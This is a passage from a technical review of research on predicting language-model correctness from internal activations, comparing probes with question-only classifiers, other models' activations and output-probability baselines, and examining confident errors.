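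The text classifier did worse on other factual questions, probably because much of what it had learned was which trivia topics the model often gets wrong. The probe beat it for every model on Notable People and Cities. According to the paper's text, the probe is the strongest method on Medals, 4 to 15 points ahead of the best alternative, but in the paper's tables the difference ranges from 4 points behind, for Qwen 2.5 7B, to 11 points ahead, for Llama 3.3 70B. The probe's lead on Notable People is also smaller in the tables, at 6 to 12 points rather than the 10 to 22 stated in the text.

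Stated confidence did poorly overall. The one large exception was Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, where its stated percentages had an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.84 for its probe. The team asked for a percentage before the model had answered and gave no examples, which is a demanding way to ask. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) instead collected confidence along with the answer, and found AUROCs on TriviaQA of 0.956 for a DeepSeek model and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet. These figures are imprecise because each model was tested on 99 questions, and DeepSeek got only about nine wrong. Still, the low scores in the table are weak evidence of what stronger models can report when asked differently.

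#### Cut-offs, layers and model size

Using a probe as a warning requires a cut-off score, and a cut-off chosen on trivia often failed on other datasets. Kadavath and colleagues also found this problem, which AUROC does not show because it measures only ranking. For Ministral 8B, the trivia direction ranked the Cities questions well (AUROC 0.84), but its accuracy with the trivia cut-off was 0.50. A direction and cut-off fitted to Cities reached 0.77. For Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, the corresponding accuracies were 0.52 and 0.94.

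Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe the signal as emerging midway through the model's computation. That fits five of their models, whose best layers were between 44% and 79% of the way up. It also fits *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), which used TriviaQA data to select layers about 60% of the way up in two reasoning models. Llama 3.3 70B is the exception, as its best layer for trivia was 76 of 80. On arithmetic, its layer 32 did better than layer 76, with an AUROC of 0.98 instead of 0.84.

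The team also reports that the signal was strongest and most consistent in this 70-billion-parameter model. The model had the highest AUROC on TriviaQA and Medals, but the second lowest on Notable People, and it was at chance on GSM8K. Because the team tested only one model of this size, it is hard to say whether size explains its results. Probes on larger models needed fewer training questions to reach their best performance. Training on more trivia questions did not change performance on GSM8K.

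The choice of training questions also mattered. Most of the directions learned from the smaller datasets were nearly perpendicular to one another, and some worked only on their own dataset. The team concluded that some of these directions capture cues specific to one dataset. The direction learned from TriviaQA worked best on other datasets, which the team attributed to TriviaQA's variety.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks, both using activations from before the model began its answer. Under ordinary generation, the networks predicted correctness little or no better than the linear probes. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length before answering, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.64 and the network's was 0.76. Linear probes may therefore understate how well a reasoning model's activations can predict whether its answer will be correct.

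#### Where "I don't know" answers fall

Some of the models occasionally answered "I don't know", although the prompt told them to answer in a fixed format. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the questions answered this way had the lowest scores, lower than questions the models attempted and got wrong. They suggest the direction could therefore also be read as a measure of confidence.

This is suggestive, but the result follows partly from the method. The team counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when computing the direction, so activations from those questions helped define its low end. A cleaner test would compute the direction without those questions and then measure where their activations fall along it.

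### Estimating knowledge from a name

A probe can partly predict how well a model will answer questions about a subject without seeing the questions. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) gave each model only the words "This document describes" followed by a name, such as Napoleon. They averaged the activations at the last token of the name across three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way up the model. The probe computed a weighted sum of these averaged activations and mapped it to a number between 0 and 1, which was its prediction of the share of questions about that subject that the model would answer correctly.

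The data covered 3,472 subjects, with about five questions each on facts such as birthplace and religion. No subject appeared in both the training and test sets. Across six models, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the model's accuracy on each subject. That is a strong result given how noisy the accuracy measurements are. With five questions per subject, the measured accuracy of a model with a true accuracy of 50% would have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points from chance alone.

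The subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.32 with accuracy. Raw page views are a weak baseline because a few famous subjects have enormous counts. Gottesman and Geva also tried the logarithm of page views. In a related test of predicting the share of true claims in biographies written by the model Vicuna 13B, the logarithm had a correlation of 0.65, almost equal to the probe's 0.66. The probe did better in every other comparison.

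The probe seems to measure how much information the model has linked to the subject's name. Geva and colleagues had found that early layers add related information to a subject's vector. Gottesman and Geva translated these vectors into the words that each vector made more likely, and a probe trained on those words worked as well as the original. Meaningful words such as "Senator" and "Players" raised the predicted accuracy, while stray abbreviations and word endings lowered it.

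The information in a vector can differ from the model's answers. The pair trained Llama 2 7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects. On average, the model's accuracy on the chosen subject rose by 0.16 and the probe's score for it rose by 0.18, even though they had fitted the probe before this training. Accuracy on other subjects fell, but their scores barely changed. In 85 such cases, average accuracy dropped from 0.50 to 0.24, while the average score went from 0.46 to 0.49.

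To find out why, they copied the subject's activations from an intermediate layer into the second-to-last layer, skipping the layers between. Accuracy returned to about its original level. The model still stored the facts, which the probe had detected, but its later layers no longer retrieved them, and the probe had not detected that failure.

Another limit, which Gottesman and Geva acknowledge, is that the method gives every question about the same subject the same score. It might predict that a model will answer 55% of questions about Napoleon correctly, but it doesn't indicate whether the model will correctly name the military academy he attended.

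### Reading before and after the answer

The probes described so far in this section read activations before the model answers. Reading them later should help, but how much depends on the token. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let four models answer freely in full sentences and trained linear probes at different token positions. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the exact answer is "Hartford", and everything after it is elaboration.

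The table gives AUROCs for TriviaQA and for Movies, a set of questions about which actor played a given role.

| Model | Questions | End of question | End of response | End of exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| | Movies | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| | Movies | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
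| | Movies | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| | Movies | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

On TriviaQA, probing at the exact answer instead of the end of the question raised the AUROC by 6 to 10 points. On Movies, it added 7 to 9 points for the two Instruct models, which were further trained to follow instructions, but only 1 or 2 for the base models. Probing at the end of the response was less reliable, and for Mistral 7B Instruct it was worse than probing at the end of the question. Orgad and colleagues describe a signal that is strong right after the question, fades as the model writes, peaks at the exact answer and partly recovers at the end of the response.

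The way the team located answers to factual questions could have favoured the exact-answer probes. They found right answers by matching them to the reference, and used a language model to find wrong ones. If the two methods chose slightly different tokens, the probe could have used their position to tell right answers from wrong ones. The team checked that the language model extracted answers successfully at least 95% of the time, but this doesn't rule out a small bias.

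The models in this study always chose the most probable next token, so the question determined the answer. Chance in choosing the answer therefore can't explain why probes do better when they read the model's activations later. The improvement must come from computation that the model had not yet done at the end of the question, or whose result was not yet in a form that a linear probe can read.

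#### Closing part of the gap

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, estimates that probing a model after it answers takes 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computation as probing it before. Kale therefore tried to train a before-answer probe to imitate an after-answer one, in three steps.

1. Train an after-answer probe on correctness labels.
2. Use it to give each training question a probability, t, that the model's answer is right.
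3. Train a second linear probe to predict t from activations recorded before the answer, by minimising the sum of (prediction − t)².

Only the second probe is needed after training. The results below are averages over five open models on factual questions from TriviaQA and two similar datasets.

| Measure | Ordinary early probe | Imitating early probe | After-answer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
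| ECE | 0.161 | 0.133 | 0.104 |

By these averages, the imitating probe closed 58% of the gap in AUROC and 49% of the gap in calibration. Kale reports 66% and 55%, possibly by averaging the individual models' percentages. Either way, a good part of the advantage of waiting was available earlier. One plausible reason is that a probability such as 0.7 gives the imitating probe more information about a question than a label of "right" or "wrong" does.

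Some of the improvement may depend on how Kale fitted the probes. The imitating probe used ridge regression, which predicts a continuous number, while the ordinary probe used logistic regression. In a smaller comparison, the imitating probe had an ECE of 0.121 with ridge regression but 0.183 with logistic regression, which was worse than the ordinary probe's 0.156. Kale also reports that imitation works with as few as 25 examples, but the after-answer probe that supplied the targets had used the full training set, so the whole method needed far more than 25 labels.

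For these early probes, Kale recorded the activations after a prompt that told the model not to solve the problem but to think briefly about how hard it was and give a confidence percentage. The prompt may have drawn out a signal that an ordinary question would not, so Kale's figures aren't directly comparable with those of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues.

The probes predicted correctness better than the confidence percentages the same models stated, by 0.11 AUROC before the answer and 0.10 after it. Kale could not probe the closed models but recorded their stated confidence. The confidence Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated after answering had an AUROC of 0.70, far below the 0.94 that *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* found for a Sonnet model. Kale used a broader set of questions, limited how far right answers could outnumber wrong ones, and asked for confidence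 separately from the answer. Any of these could account for much of the difference.

### Why good prediction has several explanations

For Mistral 7B Instruct on Notable People, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the right answers with the highest probe scores were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and those with the lowest were about the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith. These results don't show that the probe measures confidence, because a probe that tracked only how much the model had learned about each person could produce the same ranking.

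Notable People can't show whether a probe detects familiarity with a person or knowledge of the specific fact, because all its questions are about birth years. A model that has learned a lot about someone will usually have learned the year too. Gottesman and Geva's results suggest that familiarity alone might allow fairly good predictions, since they could predict accuracy fairly well from just a name.

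Probes may also be detecting question difficulty, given how well the text classifiers did on TriviaQA. Comparing different answers to the same question holds difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried this on multiple-choice questions with Ouro, a model that runs the same layers repeatedly. The probe used Ouro's activations partway through its response, and a simple classifier used the words written up to that point. In one version of the analysis, the probe's lead over the classifier was 0.131 across all responses. Among responses to the same question, it was 0.044, with an uncertainty range from −0.035 to 0.124. The test included only about 30 wrong answers, too few to tell whether the probe had any advantage with difficulty held constant.

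After-answer probes may also pick up how strongly the model favours its own answer, and the output probabilities in Orgad and colleagues' results are consistent with this. For the base version of Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, the lowest probability of any token in the exact answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the probe at the end of that answer. For the base version of Llama 3 8B, both had an AUROC of 0.82. For the Instruct versions, the probe did better than the token probability, by 11 points for Mistral and 4 for Llama. In those models, the probe may be detecting a preference for the answer that further training has distorted in the output, or something closer to correctness.

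## Whether other predictors do as well

For the advantage claim to hold, a confidence probe must beat outside predictors. It should also beat the model's own output, such as the probability the model gives to an answer, because a probe that only repeats the output probabilities adds nothing to them. In tests by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, a classifier that read only the question beat the probe on TriviaQA for most models, which already gave reason to doubt the advantage claim.

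### What a question gives away

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several cues in a question that help predict whether a model will answer correctly, without any information about the model's state. One cue is the question's format. In Mintaka, a set of general-knowledge questions, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions but only 40% of those that ask for a number. Another cue is topic. If a model has learned more science than history, a predictor can do well just by sorting questions into subjects. Popularity is also a cue, since well-known people and places appear more often in training data.

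Faulty answer keys create further cues. In the dataset ParaRel, the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. A predictor can then score well by learning a fact about the dataset, that answers to questions about fields of work are usually marked wrong.

To measure the combined effect of such cues, Seo and colleagues trained two predictors of whether Llama 3 8B would answer a question correctly. The first was a classifier that used question vectors from a small text encoder, which has 22.7 million parameters and holds little factual knowledge. The second was a probe on Llama's activations, read before it answered. This probe was a three-layer neural network, so it could pick up more than a linear probe could. They then repeated the comparison after removing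 some of the cues, either by dropping certain question formats or by testing on subject areas absent from the training set.

| Dataset | Version | Text encoder (AUROC) | Probe (AUROC) | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | original | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| | new subject areas | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Mintaka | original | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| | fewer formats, new subject areas | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
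| HotpotQA | original | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| | no two-option questions | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Explain | original | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| | new subject areas | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

The leads here are differences between unrounded scores. Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives the encoder's score on the original HotpotQA as both 0.70 and 0.68, and the lead it states on the original Mintaka is smaller than the difference between the two scores.

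On ParaRel, an encoder without access to Llama's activations came within 0.06 of the probe's score of 0.89, so the probe's score is much less impressive than it looks. Removing cues lowered both scores on every dataset. On the three datasets with short answers, the encoder lost more than the probe, which suggests that the probe was using something besides those cues. On Explain, which asks for descriptive answers, the probe lost more and its lead fell by half.

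Seo and colleagues are too generous in treating the probe's lead over the encoder as a measure of Llama's awareness of its own knowledge, because Llama is also far better at interpreting questions. Its activations can encode that a film is obscure or that a question has an unusual twist, and a probe could use this without detecting whether Llama has learned the answer. A fair outside predictor needs to interpret questions about as well as the model under test. Subtracting AUROCs also gives leads that aren't directly comparable, because a predictor at 0.83 leaves much less room for a lead than one at 0.55.

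The probes' lead over other predictors also varies a great deal between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared question-only linear probes with classifiers that used the question's words, length, topic and similar features. The tests used equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On PopQA, whose questions cover both famous and obscure subjects, the probe's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than the best of these classifiers for Llama 3.2 3B, but only 4 points higher for Qwen3-1.7B. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because the lead was only 6 points for the larger Qwen3-4B. On TriviaQA, the lead for Llama was about 21 points, more than twice the lead for Qwen3-1.7B.

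Kazei suspects that the cause is how the developers trained the models after the initial phase. Llama 3's training included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and no similar stage appears in the published descriptions of Qwen3. But simple word features are a weak predictor, and the Llama probe's 25-point lead might be smaller against a stronger one. On a set of 784 questions that Kazei wrote to separate obscure facts from events after the model's training, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B led by 3 points or less, which is within the variation between test samples.

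### Training one model to predict another

Another predictor to compare with probes is a second language model of similar ability. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to predict whether a given model's answers were right, using that model's record on past questions. They read the prediction from the probability of the word "yes", so these are not activation probes. Each model learned to predict its own record and also another model's. The main tests used the exam benchmark MMLU. The table gives AUROCs for two large models.

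| Model being predicted | What the predictor saw | Qwen2.5-72B as predictor | Llama 3 70B as predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | question | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama 3 70B | question | 0.753 | 0.747 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | question and answer | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3 70B | question and answer | 0.875 | 0.788 |

When the predictors could see Llama's answers, Qwen was much better than Llama at judging whether they were correct. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the material, since it got 83.5% of the questions right against Llama's 78.3%. A predictor that knows the right answer can compare Llama's answer with it. Knowing more helps much less when the predictor sees only the question, and in that case Qwen and Llama predicted Llama's success about equally well. Xiao and colleagues concluded that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

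The question-only figures show a possible small advantage for self-prediction. Averaging over both targets cancels out any effect of one model being a better predictor or an easier target. On this average, the two large models had an AUROC of 0.755 when predicting themselves and 0.743 when predicting each other. The same calculation for the two pairs of smaller models with published AUROCs gives leads for self-prediction of 0.009 (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B) and 0.005 (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B). All three differences are small enough that chance could explain them.

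Training on a broad record of other models' successes helped far more. Xiao and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the answers of eight models, including its own. It predicted the correctness of Qwen3-8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.867, against 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's record. The eight-model copy had about eight times as many training examples, which may account for part of the gain. But it did better even on Phi-3-mini, a model missing from its training data, with an AUROC of 0.876 against 0.853 for a predictor trained specifically on Phi-3-mini. All of these predictors saw the answers as well as the questions.

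These results show that most of what predicts correctness carries over from one model to another. They are weaker evidence about what a model's activations contain, because fine-tuning may fail to teach a model to report a signal that a linear probe could read directly.

### Probes on other models' activations

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and recorded each model's activations at the question's last token in every fifth layer. They then trained logistic regression probes to predict whether each model answered correctly, some from its own activations and others from those of the other two models. They also trained probes on activations from an embedding model of similar size, built to represent text rather than answer questions. For each target model, all the probes used the same correctness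 labels, so only the source of the activations differed.

The Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA datasets tested recall. HotpotQA's questions often combine two facts, but the team withheld its supporting documents, so the models had to answer from memory. The other two datasets tested mathematics, with competition problems in MATH and school-level word problems in GSM1K. The models could write out their working on the mathematics problems but had to answer the recall questions in at most 32 tokens.

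Each difference reported here is the AUROC of a model's own probe minus that of the best outside probe. Ashuach and colleagues also ran the test with a larger model, Qwen3 32B, as both a target and an outside source. This makes the test harder for the three smaller models, because a larger model probably represents the questions better. On the full recall test sets, averaged over layers, Gemma's own probe had a statistically significant lead of 0.017 to 0.021. For the other three models, the difference ranged from +0.002 to −0.014. On GSM1K, every model's own probe did worse than the best outside probe, by 0.011 to 0.025.

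Even Gemma's lead is hard to interpret, because in the version without Qwen3 32B, Gemma's activations were also the best outside source in seven of the nine comparisons on recall questions. They may just represent questions in more useful detail, which would help predict any model.

#### Why agreement hides an advantage

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that the outside probes did well because different models tend to get the same questions right. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of recall questions and about 75% of mathematics questions. A probe reading Gemma's activations could therefore predict whether Llama would succeed by detecting whether Gemma would. If so, the outside probes' success leaves open whether models have private information.

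A hypothetical example shows how well one model's success can predict another's. Suppose Gemma and Llama each get 60 of 100 questions right. They are both right on 50, both wrong on 30, and only one is right on the other 20. A probe that perfectly detected Gemma's success, and had no other information, would give high scores to 50 of Llama's 60 right answers and 10 of its 40 wrong ones. Its AUROC for predicting Llama's success would be about 0.79, higher than many real probes achieve on their own models. If Llama's activations held information about its success that was available nowhere else, that information would be hard to detect by comparing a Llama probe with this one.

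The team therefore kept the probes trained on all the questions but tested them only on those where the two models had opposite results. For TriviaQA, this left between 1,588 and 2,320 of 10,000 questions, depending on the pair. The table shows how much higher the AUROC of each model's own probe was than that of the best outside probe, averaged over layers, and includes Qwen3 32B. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

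| Model being predicted | Test questions | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | all | +0.017* | +0.018* | +0.021* |
| | models disagree | +0.023 | +0.034* | +0.025* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | all | +0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 |
| | models disagree | +0.032* | +0.018* | +0.020* |
| Qwen2.5 7B | all | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 |
| | models disagree | +0.016 | +0.015* | +0.015* |
| Qwen3 32B | all | −0.014 | −0.010 | −0.006 |
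| | models disagree | 0.000 | +0.022* | +0.015* |

For recall, probes on a model's own activations now had a small lead in nearly every case. When the best layer was used instead of the average, the lead was 0.030 to 0.081 for the three smaller models. For mathematics, they had no advantage. On MATH, they were 0.004 to 0.011 behind on average, and no lead was significant at the best layer. Neural-network probes showed the same difference between recall and mathematics.

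The lead on recall questions was close to zero in the early layers, became reliably positive around layers 10 to 15 (between a quarter and two-fifths of the way up), and kept growing with depth. Ashuach and colleagues connect this to fact retrieval, which differs between models. This fits Geva and colleagues' account, in which models extract facts in the upper layers. There was no such trend for mathematics.

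The paper's figure of about 5% for the recall advantage is a share of the distance between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the lead of 0.034 was 6.8% of that distance, which implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the outside probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own. So where the models disagree, even Gemma's own probe does little better than guessing. On the full TriviaQA test set, it scored about 0.75.

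#### A handicap for the outside probe

The test on disagreements may also exaggerate the advantage of Llama's own probe, because it handicaps only the outside probe. During training, an outside probe on Gemma's activations learns that Gemma's success predicts Llama's, because the two models usually agree. On the test questions, however, Llama always fails when Gemma succeeds. In the made-up example, the probe that perfectly detects Gemma's success drops from an AUROC of 0.79 to 0 on the 20 disputed questions.

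The model's own probe can therefore lead even if it does no better than chance on these questions, as long as the outside probe does worse than chance. Based on the published figures, this may have happened in three of the twelve comparisons: Llama on TriviaQA, Gemma on HotpotQA and Qwen3 32B on TriviaQA. In each, the model's own probe had an AUROC of roughly 0.50 or slightly less. In most of the others, its AUROC was about 0.52 to 0.57, so the handicap is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

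Also, the outside model is handicapped only if its activations contain a signal about its own success. If Gemma has such a signal, Llama probably has one too. The objection therefore casts more doubt on the size of the advantage than on the idea that models hold some private information.

Ashuach and colleagues address a related worry that disputed questions are harder than average and might favour a model's own probe for reasons unrelated to private knowledge. They argue that greater difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the performance of the outside probes fell much more. This is a reasonable reply about difficulty, but it does not deal with the handicap, because a success signal that points the wrong way would also make the outside probes' performance fall more.

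The same test produced no advantage in mathematics, but that doesn't settle the matter, because the handicap depends on what the outside model's activations contain. When a model has yet to work through a problem, its activations at the end of the question may indicate little beyond how hard the problem is for any model. The outside model would then have no private signal to mislead the probe. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) supports this explanation. Its probes on four reasoning models ranked problems by difficulty almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.926, and surface features of the problems explained about half of the variation in the probe's scores.

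Researchers could avoid the handicap by comparing the two probes separately on questions that Gemma, the outside model, got right and on those it got wrong. Llama's results would still vary within each group, but Gemma's would not, so they could not indicate whether Llama was right or wrong.

Ashuach and colleagues also tested how much a probe on a model's own activations depends on the names and nouns in a question. They put only those words in a sentence beginning "This text discusses", then trained new probes on the activations from that sentence to predict whether the model answered the original question correctly. The new probes' margin above chance was 54% of the original probes' margin on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA. On GSM1K, the new probes did no better than chance, since words such as "savings account" give little indication of how hard the problem is. On TriviaQA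 and HotpotQA, then, the people and things a question mentions can account for most of the probes' performance above chance, even when the text omits which fact the question asks for.

### Comparing the probe with the model's own output

Most users of a model can see only its output, so a probe is worth using only if it improves on confidence scores obtained from that output. Orgad and colleagues found that, for two base models, the lowest token probability in an answer did as well as a probe. Other studies reach different conclusions, largely because they obtain these scores in different ways.

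#### Ranking answers to the same question

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, make the strongest case for the probe. They compare answers to the same question, which removes any benefit from recognising easy questions or familiar topics. For each question, their measure of knowledge is

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

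For each of about 1,700 questions, the team sampled 1,000 answers from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and added the reference answer if no sample contained it. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Such questions have many possible answers, so a model can't do well by guessing a common one.

The study tested three output scores: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), which is the probability of "true" when the model judges a proposed answer. The linear probe used the activations after the model had processed the question and answer together.

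One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58, a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.01. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The answer's probability ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, P(True) in five, and the probe in all eight.

The probe had a higher average K than any output score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its relative lead over the best output score averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was the best output score every time. For Llama, the probe was much further ahead of the other two scores than of P(True), so a study of Llama that looked only at the probability of writing an answer would have found far more "hidden" knowledge.

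For about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. This is hard to explain if the probe only tracks how likely the model is to write an answer. Using the probe to choose answers, however, improved accuracy only modestly. Taking the most probable token at each step gave the right answer 21.2% of the time on average, compared with 22.3% for picking the sample with the highest overall probability and 23.7% for picking the one with the highest probe score.

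The comparison is also uneven because Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on labelled answers to the same four types of question, while the output scores used no training. Some of the 40% gap may therefore come from the labelled examples.

#### Training the output as well

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on questions with two possible answers. They compared a linear probe on each model's final layer with the probabilities the model gave to the answers. For GPT-J, the probe was more accurate on all three datasets.

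| Dataset | Output | Linear probe | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true or false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

On CREAK, the probe beat the output by more than 20 points, but the output was no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues think a better prompt probably exists for this dataset. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on labelled questions and answers, its output became more accurate than the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, while the probe still led by 1.7 points on BoolQ. Giving both methods labelled examples can therefore reverse the result. However, fine-tuning may also teach a model new facts or skills, so this doesn't show what the original output contained.

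Liu and colleagues found that when a model's output and a probe differed, usually one of the two had low confidence. Some researchers had described such differences as a kind of deception, where the model "knows" the truth but asserts something else, but few cases fit this description except on CREAK. Averaging the output and the probe improved accuracy in four of six cases, so the output must contain useful information that the linear probe misses.

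#### Adding the probe to what the output provides

A more direct test is to build the best possible predictor from the model's output, add the probe, and measure how much the predictions improve. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) did this in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, using Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on cybersecurity questions. Their baseline combined the chosen answer, the text and its format, the wording of the question, token probabilities, and agreement between repeated samples.

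On multiple-choice questions, adding a linear readout of the activations to the baseline raised the AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. When the baseline for Llama included the full text of its response as well as the chosen option, the gain fell to 0.039. On a recall task, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, even though the activations alone predicted errors better on this task than on multiple choice.

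However, that recall task is unusual. The models had to supply catalogue numbers for security weaknesses and attack techniques, and a response counted as an error only if it contained a number that didn't exist. The same numbers could appear in both the training and test sets, so a predictor could memorise which ones were invented. For Qwen, a predictor using only the catalogue numbers reached an AUROC of 0.983, so the activations could add almost nothing. The tiny gains on this task don't show that activations would add as little on trivia questions.

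*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports a similar result for reasoning models. Early in the reasoning, activations added little across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, response length and token probabilities. They could still help separate right from wrong answers to the same question, the kind of comparison Gekhman and colleagues made.

#### How the choice of output score changes the result

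A better prompt can improve the output score without changing the model. Seo and colleagues compared their probe with the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in Llama 3 8B's answer. A normal answer often begins by repeating words from the question, so those probabilities partly reflect grammar. Telling the model to answer in one word makes the first token more informative about the fact.

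On the versions of three datasets with fewer cues, the probe beat the ordinary first-token score but lost to the one-word score.

| Dataset, with fewer cues | Ordinary answer | One-word answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| ParaRel | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

On the original versions of these datasets, the probe outperformed both output scores. This would be expected if the probe gained more from format and topic cues than a score based only on the probabilities of a few tokens could. The one-word instruction also did not suit every task. On Explain, where the model must write a description, the probe still did better.

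The choice of output score matters on multiple-choice questions too. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted a difference-of-means direction to the activations for right and wrong answers to just fifty questions, then picked the option that scored highest along it. They compared this with picking the option whose text the model gave the highest probability as an answer to the question.

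Across five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the direction was up to 32 percentage points more accurate than the model's output on the factual tests ARC-Challenge and MMLU. On ARC-Challenge, for example, Gemma 2 2B's output was right 44.4% of the time and the direction 66.5%. In judging single answers as right or wrong, the direction had an AUROC of 0.693, against 0.578 for the probability of the text.

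Those leads don't establish that the knowledge is missing from the output. The probability of an option's text depends partly on its length and wording, and the model can't compare the options when they are scored this way. Showing the model all the options with letters, and comparing the probabilities of the letters, avoids both problems. Kadavath and colleagues got well-calibrated probabilities with this method, so it would be a stronger baseline for the direction. The direction was also fitted to fifty labelled examples, whereas no labelled examples were used for the output.

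The directions' leads over the models' output were largest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The output identified the right answer 29% to 40% of the time, depending on the model, while a direction fitted to TruthfulQA's own questions identified it 72% to 81% of the time. On these questions, a model can give a popular falsehood a higher probability than the truth, and a direction fitted to answers labeled true or false can correct for that. This might work because the activations distinguish the misconception from the truth, or because the false answers in the dataset share some other feature that the direction detects.

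## What the probe follows when the model is confidently wrong

The claim that a model's activations encode its chance of being right is hard to test on most trivia questions, because the correct answer is usually also the familiar one and the one the model endorses. To separate these properties, researchers have studied confident errors, which are wrong answers that a model produces from a strong learned association or endorses when asked.

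### How a model can be wrong and confident

Some errors disappear when the question is reworded, while others persist under every wording. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates the two because a right answer under even one wording shows that the model can recall the fact. An error that persists under every wording may be a misconception, where the model has learned something false, or a guess about something it never learned.

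Models can be confident even in errors that rewording would fix. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly on every attempt, then asked them again after a short preamble, such as a child's request for help with a school project. Some answers became wrong, and in between 10% and 40% of these errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

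Training a model to follow instructions made its errors more confident. About 20% of errors began with a token the model gave a probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral 7B, and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. Confident errors also recurred across different preambles more often than chance would predict. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the confident errors found under either of two preambles appeared under both, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

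*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found a similar gap between knowing facts and using them. In its test, a model chooses between two scientists. In one setting of Claude, for 61% of the wrong choices, the model had correctly answered separate questions about both of the facts it needed. A probe that detects missing knowledge will therefore catch only some of the wrong answers.

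### Errors that come from a strong association

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by how much they depend on the subject of the question. In one example, a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it has learned a strong link between Obama and Chicago. The same link would give the right answer to a question about where Obama studied. When a model completes the sentence for the little-known Brenda Johnston with "Portland", it has no such link.

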